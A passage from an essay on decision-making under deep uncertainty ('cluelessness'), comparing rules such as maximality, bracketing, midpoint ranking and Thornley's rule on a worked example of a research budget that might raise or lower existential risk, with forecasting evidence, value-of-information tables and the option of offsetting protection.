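This reply depends on the guess being better than chance, which Trammell (2019), in *Simplifying cluelessness*, doubts for some questions. In a passage that Lewis quotes, Trammell predicts that people's guesses are no better than random until they have thought for a certain period, which may be thousandths of a second for some questions and perhaps thousands of years for others. If the effect of the research budget is one of the slow questions, the official's 0.6 is no evidence about its sign. Lewis thinks, based on the forecasting record, that the period is usually short.

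### How well people predict the direction of an effect

Lewis offers his own forecasts as evidence. In December 2017, after almost no research, he gave a 10% chance that a country other than Britain would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the eurozone before 2019. None did. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up squared errors. In the version Lewis uses, a perfect forecaster scores 0 and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.5. He averages about 0.23, while the median forecaster on the same questions scores about 0.32.

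These scores are clearly better than chance, but they may depend heavily on base rates, the frequencies with which similar events happen. If 10% of the events in a set of questions happen, someone who answers 10% every time will score 0.18 without knowing anything else. Lewis says his referendum forecast relied mostly on a base rate. No such base rate exists for the effect of research on human extinction. Lewis answers that forecasters often have to go well beyond base rates. For example, a forecaster in 2019 who read rumours that the White House chief of staff was in trouble had to judge how much the rumours raised the chance that he would leave.

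A large experiment tested predictions closer to the official's problem, because the forecasters had to predict what different actions would cause. DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, paid nearly 10,000 people on an online platform to press the "a" and "b" keys alternately for ten minutes. Each worker received one of 18 treatments, such as a bonus for every 100 points or a comparison with other workers. The researchers then asked 314 academics to predict the results, and 208 gave complete answers. The academics saw the results of three treatments and predicted how hard people had worked in the other 15.

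The average of the experts' forecasts correlated at 0.77 with the actual results and was more accurate than 96% of the individual experts. Averaging just five forecasts greatly improved accuracy. Neither professors with more citations nor people who had studied the topic were more accurate, although the experts had expected both to be. Accuracy on some of the forecasts predicted accuracy on the rest much better than citations or field did. The top fifth of the students, chosen partly in this way, beat the experts by 15%.

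The most useful result for the official is how well people ranked the treatments, since a choice between two options depends on which is better. The average individual's ranking had a correlation of about 0.4 with the true one, which on the usual bell-curve assumptions means putting about 64% of pairs in the right order. The experts' combined forecast had a correlation of 0.83, or about 82% of pairs. The online workers predicted the level of effort less accurately than the experts, but their combined ranking had a correlation of 0.95.

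DellaVigna and Pope warn that the results may not carry over to other settings, because the task was artificial and the forecasters spent only a few minutes on it. A bigger difference from the research budget is that each treatment acted directly on the workers and the experiment was over in ten minutes, while each of the official's entries has at least two links. If she were right about the direction of each link 64% of the time, independently, she would be right about the overall direction of a two-link chain only 54% of the time, including the cases where two errors cancel.

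### Predictions decades ahead

Much less evidence exists on long-range forecasts. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that most arguments on the subject are anecdotes about predictions that look brilliant or foolish in hindsight. A proper experiment takes at least ten years to produce results.

*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) uses forecasts that Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997. He asked specialists and generalists for probabilities 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. The questions included which countries would declare that they had nuclear weapons and prove it with a test explosion, and whether national borders would change. By 2022, all of the forecasts could be scored.

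The researchers chose outcomes that change slowly, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance. Specialists predicted the spread of nuclear weapons better than generalists, but had no advantage in predicting border changes. Accuracy also fell faster as forecasts extended further ahead on topics where specialists had no advantage in the shorter forecasts. The surprise finding, according to the follow-up article *Exploring the Limits on Meliorism*, was that specialists succeeded in separating countries that would get nuclear weapons from those that wouldn't, as far as 25 years ahead.

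Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their study. The samples were small, the probability scale was flawed and the forecasters had little time to think. The researchers had no test of knowledge, so they identified experts by postgraduate education and professional identity. Some of the questions were also easy in part, because Pakistan was obviously more likely than Iceland to build a nuclear bomb.

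In one check that bears directly on existential risk, the researchers rescored the forecasts as if history had gone differently. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons before 2022, but would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. Forecasters who thought nuclear war unlikely may have been right about the risk or merely lucky. In 1997 the researchers also collected forecasts of nuclear war over the next 50 and 100 years, which they can't fully score until 2097.

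*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg, Jacobs, Hickman and Tetlock, 2025) reports the first results of a tournament on existential risk that combined forecasting with persuasion. Such a tournament can reveal how much well-informed people disagree about the risk, and questions about nearer events can show who is generally accurate. But it can't show who is right about the direction of a diffuse effect, because an estimate of the total risk doesn't imply how one research programme would change it.

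### Choosing a value for p

The forecasting evidence supports giving some weight to judgements about the direction of an effect, especially when several people make them independently and the official averages the results. This evidence is much more relevant to the link from an action to an intermediate variable than to the link from that variable to existential risk. For example, social scientists can check whether grants speed up progress in biology, but not whether faster progress makes extinction more likely.

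The official can therefore estimate the links separately and combine them by the earlier rule for two-link chains. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities that she is right about each link, that rule gives

2*p* − 1 = (2*p*₁ − 1) × (2*p*₂ − 1).

Suppose she is 90% confident that the programme would speed up biology overall, rather than slow it by drawing scientists away from faster private work, but only 55% confident that faster biology raises existential risk. The two factors are 0.8 and 0.1, which multiply to 0.08, so *p* is 0.54. Even complete certainty that the programme would speed up biology would raise *p* only to 0.55.

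With *m* still at its upper bound, the expected cost is $270 million at a stake of $10^16 and $2.7 billion at $10^17. Both are below the $4 billion benefit, so she should fund the research. At $10^19, the cost is about $270 billion, so she should reject the research. That rejection depends on her 55% estimate. If she put the probability at 49%, she should fund the research at every stake.

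## Choosing when the estimates range from harmful to beneficial

At the largest stake, the official's decision can depend on whether she puts the probability of harm at 0.54 or 0.49, and she has no good reason to prefer one number to the other. Some philosophers think that in such a case she should keep the whole range of reasonable estimates instead of settling on one, and decide by a rule made for ranges. Several such rules exist, and they lead to conflicting decisions.

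### Imprecise probability

An imprecise probability represents a belief with a set of probability assignments instead of one number. Philosophers sometimes picture the set as a committee. Each member has precise opinions, and the person believes only what every member accepts. If the members' probabilities for rain run from 20% to 70%, she has no view on whether rain is more likely than not, but she believes its probability is below 80%.

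In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) use such sets because, as Mogensen argued against best guesses, an exact number would be arbitrary. They suggest that a probability assignment belongs in the set if it is compatible with the evidence, though they admit that compatibility is hard to define. They also reject taking a weighted average of the set's members, because the weights would be as arbitrary as a single number.

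The set shouldn't be as wide as possible. Rinard argues in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision* that even a person with no evidence shouldn't spread her belief over everything from 0 to 1, partly because this can stop her from learning. Suppose she draws marbles from an urn she knows nothing about, and some members of her committee are so sure the next marble won't be green that a hundred green marbles hardly change their minds. After those draws, her range for the probability that the next marble is green still extends almost down to 0.

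The official can use the two careful estimates from before, 0.45 and 0.6, as her range for the probability of harm. She keeps the size of the effect at the upper bound of 3.3 in 10 million. Including the direct benefit, the research is worth between −$2.7 billion and +$7.3 billion at a stake of $10^17, and between −$663 billion and +$337 billion at $10^19. At $10^16, she should fund it on either estimate.

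### A choice between two charities

Philosophers usually test the rules on a simpler case from *Maximal Cluelessness* (Mogensen 2021). A donor can give to the Against Malaria Foundation or to Make-A-Wish, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. According to *Summary: Maximal Cluelessness*, a post on the EA Forum, the malaria charity saves a child's life for about $5,000, while a wish costs about $7,500 on average. The malaria charity looks far better until the donor considers how a larger population might affect the long-term future.

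Kollin and colleagues assign invented numbers to the choice. It can benefit or harm a child at risk of malaria, an ill child with a wish, and future generations, who suffer if resources run out.

| Donation | Child at risk of malaria | Child with a wish | Future, if resources run out | Future, if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria charity | 10 | 0 | −100 | 50 |
| Make-A-Wish | 0 | 1 | −100 | 50 |

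If the donor grants the wish, the chance that resources run out is 0.3, and the expected value is 1 + 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 100 = 6. If she pays for bednets, the chance *p* could be anything from 0.3 to 0.8. The expected value is then

10 + 50 × (1 − *p*) − 100 × *p* = 60 − 150*p*,

which runs from 15 down to −60. The bednets are the better choice if *p* is below 0.36 and the worse one if it is above.

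### Maximality

Under the rule of maximality, an option is permissible unless another is better on every probability assignment in the set. The donor may therefore choose either charity. Kollin and colleagues consider this the natural extension of expected value because, if the probability assignments disagree about which option is better, neither is determinately better, and someone who cares only about consequences has no reason to forbid either.

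Effective altruists, who try to do the most good with their money and time, would find this verdict very unwelcome because they rank charities by how much good they do and put the malaria charity near the top. Mogensen concludes that no compelling decision theory supports their usual rankings if we take the long-term future seriously and admit our deep uncertainty about it.

Many people conclude that maximality permits too much. Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, imagines a group of beings who will be tortured for life. Doing nothing helps none of them. Trying to help has an expected effect between adding a nanosecond of torture and preventing all of it. Maximality permits either choice, because one extreme estimate can override a preference that all the others support. If trivial new evidence then rules out the added nanosecond, helping becomes obligatory.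 Lewis, who defends single best guesses, also objects to letting one estimate override the rest, as do Mogensen and Thorstad (2022).

The research budget shows how insensitive maximality is to the size of the direct benefit. At a stake of $10^19, the worst estimate puts the expected harm at $667 billion, so maximality would still permit the official to turn the budget down if the direct benefit were $400 billion instead of $4 billion. Kollin and colleagues answer that critics who reject imprecise probabilities on such grounds are judging a description of belief by whether they like the choices that follow from it. This is a fair defence of the description, but it gives little help to someone who wanted the rule to guide her choice.

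Another objection is that a person who follows maximality can lose value without gaining anything in return. Suppose the official can swap the research programme for no programme, and later swap back to the same programme with $100 million cut from its benefits. Each swap is permissible on its own, since neither option is better on every assignment, but together they lose $100 million in benefits. The usual reply is that she should judge whole plans. Swapping twice is worse on every assignment than never swapping, so she shouldn't start that plan, and if she has already made the first swap, she shouldn't make the second.

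### Worst cases and midpoints

A cautious donor might choose the option whose worst expected value is highest. The worst figure for the bednets is −60 and the only figure for the wish is 6, so she would choose Make-A-Wish. In Vinding's torture case, someone following the same rule would do nothing, to avoid risking an extra nanosecond.

The rule's result also depends on the baseline. If the official measures both options against not funding the research, rejecting it scores 0 and funding it has a worst case of −$663 billion, so she should reject it. If she measures them against funding it, funding scores 0 and rejecting has a worst case of −$337 billion, so she should fund it. To avoid this dependence, she would have to estimate the total value of the future under each option, which is much harder than estimating the difference between them.

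Vinding would rather compare options by degree. He keeps maximality's verdict where one option is better on every assignment. Otherwise, he suggests, though only as an example of a graded rule, that one could calculate

degree = (midpoint of *A* − midpoint of *B*) ÷ (half-width of *A* + half-width of *B*),

where the midpoints and half-widths describe the two ranges of expected value. A positive result favours *A*, and a result close to zero means that the case for either option is weak. For the two charities, the range for the bednets has a midpoint of −22.5 and a half-width of 37.5, while the wish has a midpoint of 6 and no width. The degree is (−22.5 − 6) ÷ 37.5 = −0.76, a fairly strong verdict against the malaria charity.

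The midpoint rule avoids the sudden jumps that maximality produces, and it always gives the direct benefit some weight. Vinding defends the midpoint as favouring neither optimism nor pessimism and minimising the largest possible error. But in the charity example, the rule amounts to setting *p* at 0.55, halfway between 0.3 and 0.8. If the top of the range were 0.4, the rule would favour the bednets. Someone who thought a single number was arbitrary may well think the ends of the range are arbitrary too.

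The philosopher Jesse Clifton raised a more technical objection in the discussion of Vinding's essay. The verdict can reverse when both options are given the same background consequences, which the choice does not affect. Vinding confirmed this with an example. Under four probability assignments, *A* is worth 1, −1, −1 and −1, and *B* is worth 0, 0, 0 and −2, so *A* has the higher midpoint, 0 against −1. Adding a background worth −1, −1, 1 and 1 changes *A* to 0, −2, 0 and 0 and *B* to −1, −1, 1 and −1, so *B* now has the higher midpoint. Vinding doubts that this is a defect, since the background changes what people should expect from the total. Still, it is strange that a government would have to know about everything else in the world before it could compare two programmes.

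### Bracketing

Most people react to the charity example by thinking that the donor should save the child and ignore the future, since she has no idea how her donation affects it. **Bracketing** turns this reaction into the rule that one should decide based only on the consequences one is not clueless about. Kollin and colleagues develop two versions.

In bottom-up bracketing, the donor considers each affected party separately, sets aside any for whom the comparison is unclear, and adds up the effects on the rest. After setting the future aside, she counts a gain of 10 from the bednets for the child at risk of malaria and a loss of 1 for the other child, so she should choose the malaria charity.

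Strictly, she can't set the future aside with the published numbers. With *p* between 0.3 and 0.8, resources are always at least as likely to run out with the bednets as with a wish, so future generations are never better off with the bednets and sometimes worse off. By the paper's own definition that is a clear comparison, and bracketing then gives no verdict on the two charities. Starting the range at 0.25 fixes the example. The bednets are then worth between −60 and 22.5, bracketing favours them as intended, and the other rules give the same advice as before, with Vinding's degree at −0.6. Under bracketing, probable harm to future generations drops out of the calculation if they might instead benefit, and stays in if a benefit is ruled out.

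Bottom-up bracketing has a serious flaw. It can violate statewise dominance by picking an option whose total is worse whatever happens. Suppose that option *A* gives Ann 1 and gives 10 to either Bob or Cath, depending on an event whose probability nobody knows. Option *B* gives Ann nothing and gives 20 to whichever of Bob and Cath gets nothing under *A*. The total is always 11 under *A* and 20 under *B*. But it is unclear which option is better for Bob, and likewise for Cath, so the rule sets both aside and picks *A* because it is better for Ann.

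Top-down bracketing avoids this by comparing the options for groups of people. The donor finds the largest groups for which the comparison is clear and, if it favors the same option in each, chooses that option. In the example with Ann, the comparison is clear for all three people together, so the choice should be *B*. For the charities, the largest such group is the two children, so the donor should choose the bednets. Kollin and colleagues prefer this version because it never contradicts a comparison that is clear when everyone is counted.

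Both versions can rank options in a circle. In the following case, the probability of the event is again completely unknown.

| Option | First person | Second person, if the event happens | Second person, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A* | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| *B* | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| *C* | 0 | 10 | 20 |

It is unclear whether *A* or *B* is better for the second person, so the choice between them depends on the first person's interests, which favor *A*. *B* is preferred to *C* for the same reason. But *C* is better than *A* for the second person by either 8 or 10, which outweighs the first person's loss of 2, so *C* is preferred to *A*.

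Someone with such preferences seems open to exploitation. She starts with *A* and can swap it for *A*-minus, which is slightly worse for everyone. If she refuses, she can swap *A* for *B*, and if she refuses that, for *C*. Reasoning backwards, she sees that she would take *C* over *A* at the last step, so at the middle step she is choosing between *B* and *C* and would take *B*. At the first step she is therefore choosing between *A*-minus and *B*, and she takes *A*-minus, although she could have kept *A* by refusing every swap.

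Kollin and colleagues reply that she should first discard any plan whose outcome is clearly worse, with everyone counted, than the outcome of another plan she could carry out. *A*-minus and *A* are both clearly worse than *C*, so only the plans that end in *B* or *C* remain. Bracketing favours *B*, and she never gives up value for nothing. But she turns down *A*-minus to get *B*, even though she should take *A*-minus if those were her only two options. They aren't confident that this is the best way to extend bracketing to a series of choices, and they suspect it sometimes fails to recommend gathering useful information.

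If bracketing is right, people who want to do good should mostly work on near-term problems, since distant effects are usually the unclear ones, though this depends on what they bracket. Anthony DiGiovanni, a co-author of the paper, has since become pessimistic about getting advice from any well-motivated version of bracketing. Bednets are plausibly good for some people in the far future and bad for others, so a donor who considers each person separately may reach many clear but conflicting verdicts, with no way to balance them.

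### Heuristics that ignore far effects

In a 2020 paper on heuristics for clueless agents, Thorstad and Mogensen reject rules for imprecise probabilities because they think these rules permit too much. They defend the simpler policy of choosing by a heuristic, a rule of thumb that uses only part of the available information. They think a clueless person can reasonably use a heuristic that ignores distant effects, without comparing total expected values.

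DiGiovanni objects that choosing an action with a heuristic doesn't by itself make the action better. People need some reason to believe that the heuristic tracks total consequences. Take-the-best and equal weights are well regarded because they performed well on tasks with known answers, and no heuristic has a similar record on the far future.

The official can at least work out when ignoring far effects would be the better policy. Suppose, as before, that the true effects of research programmes on existential risk average zero and have a standard deviation of 10 in 100 million. At the largest stake, $10^19, that standard deviation is $1 trillion. If she funds every programme, she gets $4 billion in direct benefits from each, and the far effects average out. If she funds only those that she guesses are good for the far future, she forgoes half the direct benefits but gains on the far effects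 if her guesses are better than chance. With bell-shaped distributions, guessing is the better policy if her guesses correlate with the truth at more than 0.005, which means getting the sign right more than about 50.2% of the time. At a stake of $10^16, ignoring the far effects would be better even if her guesses were perfect.

### The unawareness argument

DiGiovanni thinks our judgement gives us no guidance about total consequences. His argument, which he restates in *Cluelessness: Summary of the argument* (2026), starts from unawareness, which means that people conceive of many possible outcomes only coarsely and of others not at all. The argument has three premises.

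1. To prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, it isn't enough that the action seems good. We need grounds to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give it the higher expected value.
2. If our understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, we have no grounds to expect that the idealised value of one action would be higher than, lower than or equal to that of the other. Neither an exact number nor a "best guess" fills the gap.
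3. For any pair of actions, our understanding of the total consequences is that coarse.

It follows that nobody is justified in preferring any action to any other based on its total consequences for everyone. DiGiovanni still thinks people can have reasons to be honest or compassionate that don't depend on the whole future.

Much of the support for the third premise comes from past reversals. People trying to improve the long-term future have repeatedly discovered considerations that made a seemingly good action look bad, or the reverse, as in Bostrom's chain of arguments about nanotechnology. Kollin and colleagues take further examples from a 2025 paper by Friederich. Cutting nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely, and even warnings about catastrophic risks could give malicious people ideas. DiGiovanni infers that people will probably make more such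 discoveries. He adds that we lack the deep understanding of mechanisms and the run of past successes in similar cases that justify trusting intuition elsewhere.

The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill accept part of this. They observe that anyone in the Middle Ages who wanted to help the distant future would probably have overlooked the benefits of science, and so the value of developing it sooner. But they see no difference in principle between unawareness and ordinary uncertainty, since in both cases people lack information and can still make trade-offs. DiGiovanni answers that people who are unaware of some outcomes, unlike those who are merely uncertain, can't say exactly which outcomes they are trading off.

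In a 2021 paper, Greaves and MacAskill also doubted that reasonable ranges are wide enough to cause trouble. Kollin and colleagues quote them as saying that no reasonable set of probabilities includes one on which work to reduce the risk from AI saves only 0.001 lives per $100. Kollin and colleagues call this overconfident, because such work can backfire. Greaves and MacAskill's argument is stronger for programmes aimed at a known danger than for the research budget, whose two largest entries point in opposite directions.

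DiGiovanni rejects a different reply, that unknown effects cancel because we don't know whether they are good or bad. Each time we discover an effect, we learn something about the kind of effects still to be found, so we can no longer treat the undiscovered ones as evenly balanced. Greaves limits cancellation to simple cluelessness for much the same reason.

Another critic, Ngo, points out that people making everyday decisions also have coarse models and overlook things, yet nobody calls them clueless. DiGiovanni answers that people are clueless when the verdict changes with arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. He seems to be right about the research budget at the largest stake, because the verdict there depends on whether the official expects three or four further reversals, and nobody could defend one number over the other. Suppose her list implies that the research is harmful,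 and she expects the reversals to turn up at random. An even number of them would leave the list's verdict unchanged. If she expects three on average, the chance of an even number is 50.12%, and the expected harm is $8 billion, enough to reject the research. If she expects four, the expected harm falls to about $1 billion, and she should fund it.

This doesn't establish the argument's conclusion for every choice. Vinding notes that the record of reversals is also a record of successful inquiry, since people found the mistakes by thinking. The philosopher Richard Chappell thinks some actions are so plainly better than others that any argument to the contrary must contain an error, and people who agree with him can challenge the first premise. DiGiovanni replies that nobody can simply see which action has better total consequences. He thinks the most promising places to look for a mistake are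 the first premise and the part of the second that rules out best guesses.

If people may set aside the effects they are clueless about, they should probably favour near-term causes, but if they ought to use their best guesses about those effects, they should look for as many strange and distant considerations as they can and include them all.

### Thornley's reply and the essay competition

In August 2026 the EA Forum held a competition for critiques of the unawareness argument. Elliott Thornley, Shulman's co-author on catastrophe spending, won first prize. In *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, Thornley (2026) attacks both the first premise and the step from the premises to the conclusion.

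A person may be so clueless about a claim X that her probabilities for it run from below 1% to above 99%. She can bet on X and save 100 lives if it is true, bet against X and save 100 lives if it is false, or save one life for certain. Neither bet is better than the certain option on every probability assignment in her set, so by the first premise she has no grounds to prefer either bet to it. But on every assignment, at least one of the bets is far better than the certain option. Thornley calls an option that is best on no assignment in the set "nowhere-optimal", and he thinks it would plainly be wrong to choose such an option.

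He then adds a fair coin. If she bets on X after heads and against X after tails, she saves 50 lives in expectation whatever the probability of X. That beats saving one life for certain on every probability assignment, so even by DiGiovanni's standards she is justified in preferring the coin toss. A known result in game theory generalises this. If an option isn't optimal on any assignment, some random mixture of the other options beats it on every assignment, provided the number of options is finite and the set of probabilities is suitably well-behaved. Conversely, if an option is the single best on some assignment, nothing can beat it on all of them.

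Thornley's rule is therefore to avoid nowhere-optimal options and choose freely among options that are uniquely best under at least one of the probability assignments being considered. An easy way to find such an option is to maximise expected value using the probabilities one would give if forced to. Clueless people who did this would behave almost exactly like people who trust their best guesses.

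The rule is harder to apply than it first appeared. Thornley argued that a $5 donation to Make-A-Wish is nowhere-optimal because no amount of reflection could show that $5 is better than both $4.99 and $5.01. A commenter pointed out that all three could tie, so $5 need not be worse than something else on every assignment. Thornley conceded that the test fails. The same problem arises with funding half of the research budget. If costs and effects shrink in proportion, half funding is never the single best choice, but it ties with full funding and no funding on the assignment where harm and benefit exactly balance.

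The competition drew 76 essays (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). Vinding shared second prize with a pseudonymous defender of bottom-up bracketing, who argued that reasons to help come from individual people. On this view, if one person has a clear complaint against an option and nobody else has a clear complaint either way, a favourable total shouldn't override that complaint. Mogensen, one of the judges, wondered who counts as an individual. If "Twiggy" names whoever would receive the 20 under option *B*, then *A* is certain to be worse for Twiggy, so the first person is no longer the only one with a clear complaint.

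The judges withheld a further prize of up to $50,000, reserved for an outstanding entry, because the essays hadn't significantly changed their minds. That was a demanding test, because all three judges (DiGiovanni, his co-author Clifton, and Mogensen) had already published on how serious cluelessness is.

Clifton admired Thornley's argument but thought that being best on one assignment gives an option very little support. Continuing to work for a fairly responsible AI company might be the best option on one assignment and terrible on another, where the best option is to leave and campaign for a pause. He would not let such weak support outweigh common-sense morality. He also found it odd to prefer a coin toss between two options to a third option when, however the coin lands, one will no longer prefer the result to the third. His main worry about Vinding's essay was that the ends of the range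 are too vague for anyone to say even to what degree one option is better.

### What each rule implies for the research budget

The rules agree if only people now alive count, and disagree as soon as the stake is ten times larger.

| Rule | Stake of $10^16 | Stake of $10^17 | Stake of $10^19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess of 0.54 | Fund | Fund | Reject |
| Maximality | Fund | Either | Either |
| Best worst case, measured against not funding | Fund | Reject | Reject |
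| Vinding's midpoints | Fund | Fund (0.47) | Reject (−0.33) |
| Bracketing the future | Fund | Fund | Fund |
| Heuristic that ignores far effects | Fund | Fund | Fund |
| Thornley's rule | Fund | Either | Either |
| Unawareness argument | Outside its scope | No impartial reason either way | No impartial reason either way |

At the largest stake, a small change in the official's range would reverse the verdict based on midpoints. If the range started at 0.40 instead of 0.45, its midpoint would be 0.5 and the good and bad effects would cancel, so the $4 billion would make funding the better choice.

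Whether bracketing favours the programme depends on how dangerous it is to people now alive. Spread evenly over 8 billion people, the direct benefit is 50 cents each. If the probability of harm is 0.6, the added risk costs each of them about 8 cents, so each is clearly better off and the official should fund the research on their behalf. If she suspected that this programme was ten times as dangerous as a typical one, the cost could reach 83 cents. It would then be unclear whether anybody, present or future, would be better off, so bracketing person by person would give no verdict. She could still get one by bracketing periods of time instead of people and counting only the next ten years, but she would need a reason to divide the effects that way.

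When a rule permits either choice, the official can decide by reasons that don't depend on total consequences. A government has duties to its own citizens, who would gain most of the $4 billion, and a duty to spend their money as the law requires. Those duties favour funding the research, but they would also favour many programmes that she would have refused if she had trusted her best guess.

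## Changing the option, learning more or paying for targeted protection

At the larger stakes, the decision rules disagree about the research budget because so much depends on whether the research raises or lowers existential risk, which nobody knows. But the official doesn't have to take the programme as the ministry proposed it. She can cut its riskiest parts, study the question before deciding, buy protection alongside the research, or look for a version that does acceptably either way.

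### Redesigning the programme

On the official's list, faster dangerous technology scores −30 in units of 1 in 100 million, and the whole programme scores −18. Suppose work on pathogens and weapons accounts for two-thirds of that −30, but only a tenth of the budget ($100 million) and a tenth of the direct benefits ($500 million). Dropping this work would lower the net direct benefit from $4 billion to $3.6 billion and raise the programme's score from −18 to +2. At a stake of $10^16, the programme's total value would rise from $2.2 billion to $3.8 billion. At $10^19, a loss of $1.8 trillion would become a gain of about $200 billion.

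At the larger stake, this result could easily reverse. Vaccine researchers often need the same pathogens, so the exclusion might also reduce the +10 for protective technology. If it halved that figure, the total would be −3 and the programme would again lose about $300 billion. Other funders might also take over the excluded projects. If they took over half of them, the total would be −8. At the smaller stake, the exclusion is worthwhile in all these cases.

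The official can also make the programme easier to stop. In *Shaping the Future*, Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005) recommend policies with built-in ways to change course. Their example from climate policy is a "safety valve" that keeps emissions cuts from becoming too expensive. For the research budget, the government could release $200 million a year for five years and stop if it saw a warning sign. Since nobody can observe existential risk directly, the sign would have to be something like a rival government announcing a matching programme. If the sign appeared after two years and the harm was proportional to spending, stopping would avoid 60% of the harm.

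Being able to end a programme limits some risks better than others. Rivalry may ease when the programme ends, but a published method for making a pathogen stays available after the funding stops. Good scientists may also avoid a programme that could close in two years.

### What it is worth to know the sign

The value of information is how much learning something before a decision improves the decision's expected result. Suppose the official puts the probability of harm at 0.6 and the size of the effect at the upper bound of 3.3 in 10 million. At a stake of $10^16, she should fund the research whether the effect is harmful or beneficial, so learning its sign with certainty is worth nothing.

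At $10^19, she would reject the research if she had to decide now. There is a 40% chance that perfect knowledge would lead her to accept it instead, and the research would then be worth about $3.3 trillion. The knowledge is therefore worth 0.4 × $3.3 trillion, or about $1.3 trillion.

A real study would be worth much less than this, because its answer might be wrong. The table shows what a study would be worth if it were equally likely to find the right sign whether the research was harmful or beneficial.

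| Chance that the study is right | Probability of harm after a reassuring result | Value, stake of $10^17 | Value, stake of $10^19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | $15 billion | $1.3 trillion |
| 80% | 0.27 | $8.4 billion | $670 billion |
| 64% | 0.46 | $3.2 billion | $135 billion |
| 60% | 0.50 | $1.9 billion | $1.9 billion |
| 55% | 0.55 | $0.3 billion | 0 |
| 54% | 0.56 | 0 | 0 |

If a study is right 60% of the time, a reassuring result lowers the probability of harm only to 0.5. The good and bad effects then cancel, leaving her only the direct benefit. If the study is any less reliable, she should reject the research at the largest stake whatever the result, so the study is worthless. Judging by DellaVigna and Pope's experiment, the average academic would be right about a two-link chain only 54% of the time.

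The value of learning more also depends on which link she studies. She earlier estimated a 90% chance that the programme would speed up biology and a 55% chance that faster biology would raise existential risk. At the largest stake, settling the first link would be worth about $34 billion. Settling the second would be worth about $1.2 trillion, but nobody can test that link.

Studying the question also has drawbacks. At a discount rate of 7%, waiting a year reduces the value of a $4 billion benefit by about $260 million, and at the smallest stake nothing offsets this loss. Some studies are themselves dangerous. Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, gives the example of solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by releasing particles that reflect sunlight. Even small trials could weaken people's willingness to cut emissions.

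### Buying protection alongside the research

The government could pay to offset the possible harm instead of finding out whether the research is harmful. Suppose, for illustration, that spending $1 billion on a known danger lowers existential risk by 1 in 10,000. The worst-case harm from the research, 3.3 in 10 million, is about 1/300 of that reduction, so offsetting it would cost about $3.3 million, less than a thousandth of the $4 billion benefit. The official doesn't need to know the stake, because she is comparing one change in existential risk with another.

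Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package provides a published price for comparison. They estimate that it would reduce the risk of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points, with a best estimate of 0.5. But humanity might recover from such a catastrophe, and Ord's figures for nuclear war suggest that perhaps one in 50 would be existential.

| Assumed price | Cost of lowering existential risk by 1 in 10,000 | Cost of the offset |
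|---|---|---|
| Stipulated | $1 billion | $3.3 million |
| Shulman and Thornley's best estimate, if every catastrophe is existential | $8 billion | $27 million |
| Their minimum, if every catastrophe is existential | $40 billion | $133 million |
| Their minimum, if one catastrophe in 50 is existential | $2 trillion | $6.7 billion |

In the last row, the offset costs more than the research is worth. The ratio of one in 50 is a rough guess, since a nuclear war might kill far fewer than 5 billion people, but it shows that the offset may not be cheap. Estimates of the cost per year of life saved, such as the biosecurity figures that Thorstad recalculated, can't establish the price, because they also depend on how long humanity survives.

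Even a cheap offset settles the decision only if the research and the protection must go together, for instance because parliament will vote for both or neither. In that case, if the protection works, funding both is better than doing nothing, however likely the research is to be harmful. But if the government can buy the protection alone, the official still has to judge whether adding the research would help or harm on balance.

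At the stipulated price and with a stake of $10^19, $1 billion spent on protection would be worth $1 quadrillion, about 300 times the worst harm the research could do. The official might therefore also wonder why she is studying the research budget at all. In an imagined dialogue in Karnofsky's *Debating myself on whether “extra lives lived” are as good*, the utilitarian speaker similarly says that helping people today might raise or lower the risk of extinction, but that other actions are probably better targeted at reducing it.

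### The objection that protection backfires

Friederich argues that serious attempts to shape the long-term future are prone to backfire. He thinks people can ignore effects that depend on countless details, such as which child is conceived after a chance delay. Other effects are dependable, as when pressing a switch lights a lamp in any weather. He argues that efforts to reduce existential risk have several dependable effects that interact in ways that are hard to predict.

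Researchers would learn whether geoengineering works, governments would draw up plans, and aircraft might eventually release particles. But once governments see geoengineering as a realistic option, they may do less to cut emissions, and the world could end up warmer than without the research. The particles would also change rainfall. Similarly, a careful company that tries to build advanced AI before its less careful rivals may cause the technology to arrive before anyone knows how to make it safe. Subsidies for wind and solar power that exclude nuclear power and carbon capture may cut emissions quickly at first, but could make the remaining emissions very expensive to eliminate.

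The side effects of direct aid are easier to check. GiveWell examined whether the Against Malaria Foundation's bednets made mosquitoes resistant to insecticide, distorted local markets for nets, caused unequal treatment or drew skilled workers away from more urgent work. It concluded that none of these effects was likely to outweigh the benefits. Friederich thinks a similar check would be difficult for geoengineering research, because it has no comparable record to study.

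This is a serious objection to treating the $3.3 million as a guarantee, but it doesn't show that offsetting is pointless. Friederich accepts that there are plausibly excellent ways to reduce existential risk if humanity is living through an unusually dangerous period, but he claims that turning to long-term projects doesn't free anyone from cluelessness. He allows that there may be "no regrets" measures without these complications, though he finds it hard to name promising ones. Ord's examples of cleaning indoor air and testing waste water for new diseases look like better candidates than geoengineering, because they give an attacker little help.

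The official can also adjust the price for the chance that the protection backfires. If it has a probability *q* of raising existential risk by as much as she hoped to lower it, the expected reduction is only (1 − 2*q*) times the intended one. With *q* at 0.3, the offset costs $8.3 million instead of $3.3 million, and with *q* at 0.45, it costs $33 million. The offset becomes impossible only when *q* reaches 0.5. Judging whether the research's probability of harm is 0.54 or 0.49 is far harder than judging that air filters are much more likely to help than to harm.

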